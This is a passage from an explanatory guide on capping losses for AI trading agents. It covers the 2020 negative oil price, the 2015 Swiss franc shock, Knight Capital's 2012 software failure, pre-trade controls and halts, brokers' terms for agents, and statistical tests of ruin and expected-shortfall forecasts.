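An agent can safely abstain before a trade by holding cash, but once it has a position open, doing nothing is no longer safe. The nickel sellers could stop selling, but they still had to buy back what they had sold. In Liaw and Plaut's model, every commitment ends with the round, so the agent never faces this problem.

The assumption of a bounded rate of change is harder to defend. XIV's collapse depended on how many others were making the same trade, even though its average payoff may have looked like a smooth function of volatility and share prices. If an agent's inputs leave out this kind of information, two days can look almost identical and have very different risks. The algorithm also needs the value of L, and if markets change faster than the owner assumed, the trusted region can contain a disaster.

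An exploring agent usually lacks the known good starting point. An agent with one proven strategy could use the algorithm to learn which conditions it works in. But an agent with four untried strategies does not know whether any of them makes money even in normal conditions, and the best backtest is weak evidence that one does.

The noise assumption excludes much of what makes trading dangerous. In the model, losses can be unlimited only because an input can be extremely unfamiliar. In familiar conditions, payoffs stay close to their average, with tails like those of a normal distribution. But S&P 500 losses still had heavy tails after Li and Peng adjusted them for forecast volatility, so very large losses can also occur on days that look ordinary. The inputs are also not independent draws, because turbulent days come in runs.

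The algorithm's basic rule is still sensible for trading. An agent should take no position in conditions far from any it has experienced, however attractive the trade looks. But the rule does not limit how much the agent can lose in conditions it considers familiar.

### Contracts that put a ceiling on losses

An owner who wants a loss limit that holds on every path can allow only positions whose terms cap the loss. Each way of capping the loss has its own drawbacks.

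The simplest rule is to forbid borrowing and short sales, so that the owner can lose no more than the price paid and nobody else has to cover the loss. The agent then gives up strategies that profit from falling prices, and it cannot borrow to enlarge a low-risk position. The rule must also apply to futures, which let an agent take on a large position for a small deposit. It does not limit the loss to the price paid if the asset's price can go below zero.

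Options can cap the loss on positions where it would otherwise be unlimited. Suppose the agent sells a share short at 100 and pays 3 for a call option that lets it buy the share back at 120. It can then lose at most 20 + 3 = 23 per share, so a cushion of 15 allows a short position worth 65 instead of zero. If the option lasts three months and can be renewed at the same price, the protection costs about 12% of the position a year. The option's seller bears any loss above the cap. The protection fails if the option expires before the agent closes the short position, if it covers a slightly different asset, or if the seller cannot pay. An exchange can also cancel trades, as the London Metal Exchange did, so an agent that had sold its option at a profit on 8 March would have lost that profit.

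An owner with 100 can instead put 20 in a separate account for the agent and keep the other 80 elsewhere. The agent cannot spend the 80, but the owner may still owe the broker more than the 20. If a position loses 50, the broker pays the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, and can then ask the owner for the missing 30. The owner's loss is limited to 20 only if the account agreement says that the owner owes nothing beyond the deposit. The main drawback of a separate account is that it leaves the agent a smaller buffer against losses, so the broker may close its positions after a moderate loss, just before they recover.

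Limited liability provides this protection more generally. If a company owns the account, its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. The owner pays to set up and run the company, and the broker bears any loss the company can't cover. A broker that understands this may demand larger deposits or a personal guarantee, and a guarantee removes the protection. Limited liability also creates the incentive Armstrong and Brigo describe to ignore very large losses, so the agent's score should still include losses that fall on others.

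### The day oil traded below zero

On 20 April 2020, buyers of oil futures lost far more than the full price of the oil. The main US contract obliges the buyer to take 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate (WTI) crude at Cushing, Oklahoma. Traders with nowhere to store oil therefore sell before the contract expires. The contract for May delivery expired on 21 April, the day after these losses.

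The pandemic had cut demand, and producers had agreed to reduce output only from 1 May. Storage at Cushing went from about 50% full in mid-March to 76% by 17 April, according to the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Press reports suggested that customers had already reserved most or all of the rest. When the session for 20 April opened, traders still had 108,593 May contracts open, about 69% more than the average for that stage over the previous year.

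| Time (US Eastern) | Price of a barrel, May contract |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 April, close | $18.27 |
| Sunday 19 April, 6:00 p.m., session opens | $17.73 |
| Monday 20 April, 2:08 p.m. | $0 |
| 2:28 p.m. | −$39.55 |
| 2:29 p.m. | −$40.32 |
| 2:30 p.m., settlement | −$37.63 |
| Tuesday 21 April, final settlement | $10.01 |

The exchange's automatic controls paused trading during the session, but the price kept falling. Suppose the agent with an account of 95 and a floor of 80 had assumed it could lose at most 100% of a position, and had bought 15 worth of the contract at Friday's close. By Monday's settlement it would have lost 306% of the position, or about 46, leaving 49 in the account.

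The contract's price had never gone below zero in its 37 years of trading. An agent that relied on this record would have had no reason to expect a negative price, but CME Group, which owns the exchange, issued public notices about the possibility on 3, 8, 13 and 15 April. Natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe had also traded below zero in 2019. CME also prepared to change its option-pricing model, because the usual model takes the logarithm of the price, which is undefined for negative numbers. An agent whose risk code uses logarithmic returns would have had the same problem.

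The cause of the fall is still in dispute. Martin and Birchall (2020), in *Black to Negative*, blame a failure of the delivery mechanism. They note that the June contract closed at $20.43 that day, so oil for later delivery still had value. Zimbidis and Sircar emphasise forced selling by holders who could not take delivery. Among them was the Bank of China, which had sold an oil-linked product to retail investors and had to sell its futures that day. Holders closed about 88% of the open May contracts during the session. In Zimbidis and Sircar's model, this pressure can push the observed price below zero even if the price would have stayed positive with everyone able to take delivery. The CFTC's staff report listed many contributing factors without naming a cause. For that reason, one of the agency's commissioners called it "incomplete and inadequate" in Berkovitz (2020), *Statement of Commissioner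 Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*.

Interactive Brokers did not let customers hold the physically delivered contract close to expiry. But many of them held two cash-settled contracts whose final price was also −$37.63. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes how several safeguards failed together:

- The firm's price feed treated negative prices as errors and rejected them, so customers could not see them.
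- Customers could not enter orders to sell once the price was below zero.
- The system that normally closes positions in accounts without enough money did not receive the negative prices either. It overvalued the accounts and left the positions open.
- For one of the contracts, the system capped the deposit for a new position at the contract's current value. As the price fell towards zero, customers could buy more than three times as many contracts as the normal deposit of $8,462.50 would have allowed.

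The last flaw was especially dangerous because a contract for 1,000 barrels bought at $2.50 required a deposit of only $2,500 and then lost $40,130. A limit based on a position's current value would have had the same flaw, since it permits more barrels as the price falls.

Interactive Brokers (2020) reported in its second-quarter results that some customers lost more than they had in their accounts, and that the firm paid the clearing houses on their behalf. It put its own total loss at about $104 million. The CFTC required $82.57 million in compensation for 272 customers, an average of about $300,000 each. The firm had already paid this, partly by forgiving debts, and it also paid a $1.75 million penalty. Bloomberg (2021) reports that the firm said it had paid customers a total of $102 million.

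The customers' deposits had therefore not capped their losses, and the firm limited the damage by deciding to compensate them. The compensation the CFTC describes covered only losses from the price falling below zero, and only for customers who were logged in at some point during the 22 minutes of negative prices. An owner who had left an agent to trade alone could not have counted on qualifying.

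Interactive Brokers later stopped customers from opening positions in cash-settled futures during the last five trading days. The same rule in an agent's order code would have kept it from buying the May contract that week. It could still have bought the June contract, which fell by 54% between Friday's close and Tuesday's but stayed above zero. An owner could also size positions for an assumed worst price, such as −$100 a barrel, but that figure would be a guess, just as zero was. An every-path limit permits no holding in a futures contract that has no minimum price. An agent that expects oil to rise can instead buy a call option, on which it can lose no more than it paid.

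## Enforcing the limit in live markets and checking that it holds

An agent can size its positions correctly and still end below its floor, because the account keeps changing in value between the decision to sell and the last sale. Prices can also jump while the market is closed and the agent cannot sell.

On an ordinary day the delay costs little. If a share typically moves 2% a day and the agent needs one hour of a 6.5-hour session to sell, the price typically moves about 0.8% during the sale. Selling also pushes the price down. A common rule of thumb estimates this drop by multiplying the typical daily move by the square root of the agent's share of the day's trading volume, which gives about 0.6% for a tenth of the volume. In a crash both costs rise, because prices move faster and buyers withdraw. AI agents could make this worse. In a letter with five other members of the US Congress,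 Foster and Sherman (2026) warn that agents trained on similar data may all make the same trades.

### A stop-loss order sets a trigger, not a price

A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. The level determines when the broker tries to sell, but the sale price depends on what buyers will pay at that moment. The sale price is usually close to the set level, but on 15 January 2015 it was far below it for people who had bought euros with Swiss francs.

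Since September 2011, Switzerland's central bank had promised to buy as many euros as it took to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Judgment Day*, used records from the main trading platform to reconstruct the end of that policy (London time):

- At 9:29:45, orders to buy more than €450 million, almost certainly the central bank's own, disappeared.
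- At 9:30:00, the bank announced that it had dropped the minimum.
- At 9:30:44, the price broke through 1.20.
- During 9:31, there were several moments when nobody on the platform was offering to buy euros at any price.

Over 79% of the franc's rise in the first 23 minutes came from programs that trade for banks and their customers, including software that automatically closes losing positions.

Hirsch (2021), in *E-forex Trading*, describes a customer who had bought €2 million at 1.2041 francs, with a stop-loss order at 1.194 that would have limited the loss to about 20,000 francs if executed at that price. But the last price at which the bank could trade before the market dried up was still above 1.194, so the order had not been triggered. The bank suspended trading for almost an hour and then sold at about 1.04. The customer lost about 328,000 francs, 16 times the planned loss, and ended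 up owing the bank 287,642 francs. The Swiss Federal Court ruled for the bank, because reaching the stop level only triggers the order and execution necessarily comes later.

Other sellers got very different prices. Euromoney's *Spread-betting poster-child IG in the line of fire post-SNB* reports that the broker IG sold €115 million for its customers in one order and gave them a price of 0.9250 francs per euro. In an English judgment, Phillips (2020) describes 27 automated orders from a firm called CFH to sell €20.5 million at the next available price. Another firm's computer filled them almost instantly, at an average of 0.18 francs per euro. The table applies each price to the €2 million position.

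| Sale | Francs per euro | Loss in francs on €2 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the stop-loss level | 1.194 | 20,000 |
| Saxo customer, after 52 seconds | 1.186 | 36,000 |
| Hirsch's example, after 65 minutes | about 1.04 | 328,000 |
| IG's customers | 0.925 | 558,000 |
| CFH, after 17 minutes | 0.18 | 2,044,000 |

Saxo's UK arm first confirmed the customer's sale at 1.186, which left £41,789 in the account. That evening it changed the price to about 0.96, which turned the balance into a debt of £739,141. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service ruled that the broker should not have changed the price. Its decision also quotes another broker, FXCM, which sold about 200 million at 1.17 to 1.20 in the first 56 seconds and then stopped with about a billion still to sell.

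That customer's broker had closed the position because the account lacked enough money, so the ruling did not depend on a stop-loss order. Courts have been less favorable to customers in disputes over stop-loss orders. Kimberley (2019), in *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case*, reports that Denmark's Supreme Court sided with Saxo over sales below customers' stop-loss levels. According to Finance Magnates' *Lawsuit Against FXCM Regarding 2015 CHF Movements Dismissed*, an English judge found that FXCM had no duty to secure the stop-loss price.

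An owner also cannot assume that the broker can absorb the loss. Fortune (2015) reports that customers owed FXCM $225 million after the crash. According to the CFTC, FXCM had to hold about $25 million in capital at the time.

A seller can set a lowest acceptable price on an order. This would have prevented the sales at 0.18, but the position stays open, and can keep losing money, while the market is below that price.

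### How much of the loss budget to hold back

An agent that halts only when it reaches its floor has left nothing for overshoot. Let w be the largest share of a position that the agent could lose between the halt and the end of selling, including costs. If the agent may hold positions worth up to N, it should halt when the account falls to

floor + w × N.

The table shows the choices for an account of 100 with a floor of 80 and a w of 25%.

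| Held back for overshoot | Largest position | Halt at | Loss allowed before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 85 | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| 15 | 60 | 95 | 5 |

For exploration, the first row is usually best. A position of 20 can fall by 75% in ordinary trading before the agent must halt, while a position of 60 can fall by only about 8%. The smaller position therefore gives the agent much longer to find out whether the strategy works. The cushion rule from the section on position sizes needs no separate halt, because it holds back the entire remaining cushion and shrinks the position after each loss.

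Using the distance to a stop-loss order as w is a serious mistake. In Hirsch's example, the stop was 0.84% below the purchase price. An agent with an account of 95 and a cushion of 15 that used this figure as w could have borrowed enough to hold euros worth 1,785. Selling them at 1.04 would have cost it 243, about two and a half times its account.

With heavy-tailed losses, there may be no reliable value for w. Suppose large one-day losses follow a power law with a tail index of 3, and a single day's loss takes the account from 100 to 90 or lower, which triggers the halt. The chance that the same loss takes the account below 80 is (10/20)³, or one in eight. To cut this chance to 1%, the owner would have to halt after a loss of 4.3 and hold back the other 15.7. With a tail index of 2, the owner would have to halt after a loss of 2 to get the same 1% chance.

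Smaller positions make it much less likely that a loss triggers the halt. With a tail index of 3, halving the position makes one-day losses of at least 10 and of at least 20 each one-eighth as likely, so a loss that reaches 10 still has a one in eight chance of reaching 20. For this kind of loss, an owner gains more from cutting positions than from moving the halt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

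A limit also fails if the software that sends orders does not apply it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a broker lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a mistake in installing software.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares the function had traded, which was what told it when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
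2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
3. On 1 August, the eighth server received orders with that flag and ran Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that it had already filled. From 212 small customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short.
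4. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Knight had a $2 million cap on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the cap to the software that sent orders. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the cap in less than a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because they were not designed as alerts.

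### Controls between the agent and the market

An agent can make the same kind of mistake as Knight's server, and just as fast. Its owner can set up four controls, which act in this order:

1. Code checks each order before it leaves. It rejects orders that are too large, too far from the market price or apparent duplicates.
2. The code also caps total exposure across all strategies and accounts, counting every waiting order as if it had already gone through. If the cap is 60 and the agent holds 40 with orders for another 15 waiting, it may order only 5 more. Knight's position limits did not count waiting orders.
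3. An automatic halt cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones when the account reaches the halt level. It should also act when the price feed stops, when orders come much faster than usual, or when the agent's record of its positions differs from the broker's.
4. The owner, or a rule that the owner wrote in advance, decides whether to close the open positions or freeze them.

The right choice in the last step is hard to know at the time. After the franc's jump, the customer whose bank suspended trading got a better price than IG's customers. Investors who held XIV through its collapse lost almost everything.

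A sensible rule is to freeze only positions that the account could lose completely without falling below its floor. Suppose the account is at 85, the floor is 80, and the agent holds 20 in shares that it bought without borrowing. It should sell 15 and can keep the other 5 until someone can review them. The loss on a short position or a futures contract isn't capped in this way, so the agent should close it or buy an option that limits the loss.

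All four controls belong in code that the agent cannot change. They cover only trades, so the agent should have no permission to send money elsewhere. Boston 25 News reported that in February 2026 a bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it had, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own figure.

### What the rules require

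The US Market Access Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have some of these controls. They must reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold for the customer or the firm, as well as duplicate orders and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The rule was still in force in 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending its record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping*.

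These thresholds exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. A customer who has paid in 100 could lose all of it without exceeding a threshold, so an owner who wants the agent to stop at 80 has to arrange that separately.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to investment firms that use trading algorithms since January 2018. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once in an emergency. This does not close open positions, so the firm still has to decide what to do with them.

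### Brokers' terms for AI agents

Brokers that opened to AI agents in 2026 have put the risk on their customers. The Information reports that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. Boston 25 News carried a comparison of five companies' disclosures, all of which make the customer responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. The controls they describe vary:

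| Service | Controls |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separately funded account, notification of every trade, disconnection at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, with customer-set limits on capital, trade size and permitted assets |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
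| Webull | Agent connects to the customer's main account, with no separate account described |

Robinhood warns in its *Agentic Trading overview* that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Finder notes that agents built inside Robinhood's app need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns this requirement off. Approval gives the customer time to catch a mistake, but it slows an agent that needs to sell quickly.

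None of the controls in the table is a drawdown limit. A separately funded account comes closest, as long as the agent can't borrow or take positions with unlimited potential losses, and the owner doesn't add money after a loss.

Regulators have not settled how much responsibility brokers can pass on. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests firms may need to track agents' actions and restrict their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether a broker's duties change when a customer connects an outside agent, and whether the SEC requires funding or position limits. They asked for an answer by 31 July, but Boston 25 News knew of no public reply when it published its article.

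### How many runs without ruin are enough

An owner who has set a 1% limit on the ruin probability can test it by running the agent many times. If the true ruin probability in each run is p, the chance that n independent runs all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Confirming a 1% limit therefore takes about 300 runs without a single ruin. If one run ends in ruin, the owner needs about 475 runs in total to reach the same conclusion, and if two do, about 630. The owner should fix the number of runs and the number of ruins allowed before starting, because adding runs until the result looks good gives a bad strategy more than a 5% chance of passing.

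A safe agent can easily fail this test. If its true ruin probability is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without ruin.

Independent runs are also hard to get. An owner could cut 20 years of prices into 300 overlapping one-year periods, but these contain only about 20 independent years, and 20 runs without ruin give an upper bound of 14%. Robinhood's 70,000 accounts would not provide 70,000 independent runs, since one crash could hit most of them on the same day. A simulator can produce any number of independent runs, but the bound then applies only to the simulated market. If that market never jumps as the franc did, 300 runs without ruin are no evidence that the agent would survive such a jump.

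### Testing the forecasts while the agent trades

Daily risk forecasts are quicker to test than the probability of ruin, because every trading day provides a result. The usual test of value-at-risk counts the days when the loss exceeds it. The Basel Committee's version uses 250 days and a 99% value-at-risk, so a correct forecast should fail on two or three days. Up to four failures are acceptable, and ten or more put the model in the red zone. The test is weak, because even if losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, there is a 44% chance of four failures or fewer.

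Expected shortfall is harder to test because the size of each loss matters. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that many tests rely on restrictive assumptions, work only for a fixed number of days, or reach their stated error rate only in very large samples. Wang, Wang and Ziegel published a method in 2026 that avoids these problems by using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecast is right. For a loss L, a confidence level c, a value-at-risk forecast z and an expected-shortfall forecast r, it is

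e = max(L − z, 0) / [(1 − c)(r − z)].

If both forecasts are right, the numerator of this fraction equals the denominator on average, so e averages 1. If the true expected shortfall is higher than r, e averages more than 1.

The owner starts a score at 1 and multiplies it each day by 1 − s + s × e, where s is a stake between 0 and 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 while the forecasts are right is at most 1 in 20, by the argument behind Lundberg's inequality. The owner can therefore check the score every day and act as soon as it reaches 20.

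Suppose the owner forecasts that losses exceed 2 on the worst 2.5% of days and average 3 on those days, and sets s to 2%. On each day with a loss of 2 or less, the score falls by 2%.

1. After 19 such days the score is 0.68.
2. On day 20 the agent loses 9. The e-value is 7/0.025 = 280, which multiplies the score by 6.58 and takes it to 4.5.
3. After 19 more quiet days, the agent loses 10 on day 40. The score rises to 22.5, and the owner rejects the forecast.

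A test that only counted losses above 2 would have shown nothing unusual, because the forecast implies one such loss in 40 days and two is close to that. If both losses had been 3, the score would have been only 1.5.

The test reacts more slowly after a long calm period. With this stake, 250 quiet days reduce the score to 0.006, so it then needs far more bad days to reach 20. An owner can instead run twelve scores, each starting a month after the last, and compare their average with 20, counting each score as 1 until it starts. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to owners who have no value-at-risk forecast, but evidence builds up somewhat more slowly.

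Even a test the owner can read every day reacts only to losses that have already happened. In the example, the two large losses had used 19 of a budget of 20 by the time the owner rejected the forecast.

### Tightening the limit and resetting it

An owner should therefore cut positions on weaker evidence than it takes to reject a forecast. Any of these is a good reason:

- The agent suffers a return worse than its assumed worst case, even on a tiny position.
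- Its sales go through at worse prices than the owner allowed for when setting w.
- The agent, or everyone making the same trade, holds more relative to daily trading volume, as happened before XIV collapsed.
- The checks reject the agent's orders more often than before.
- The e-value score passes a lower warning level, such as 5.

Code can tighten a limit automatically, but only a person should loosen one. The agent should not be able to restart itself after a breach. In a firm, someone whose pay does not depend on the strategy should decide whether to restart it. A private owner usually has nobody else to ask, but can write down the conditions for restarting, including a waiting period, before the agent makes its first trade.

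Whoever decides should look beyond the immediate cause. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that Knight did not broadly consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. Less than a year later, those controls failed to stop such orders.

A reset also gives the agent a new loss budget, so the total loss can be far larger than the owner first agreed to. The same problem arises with the restart rules in the section on position sizes.
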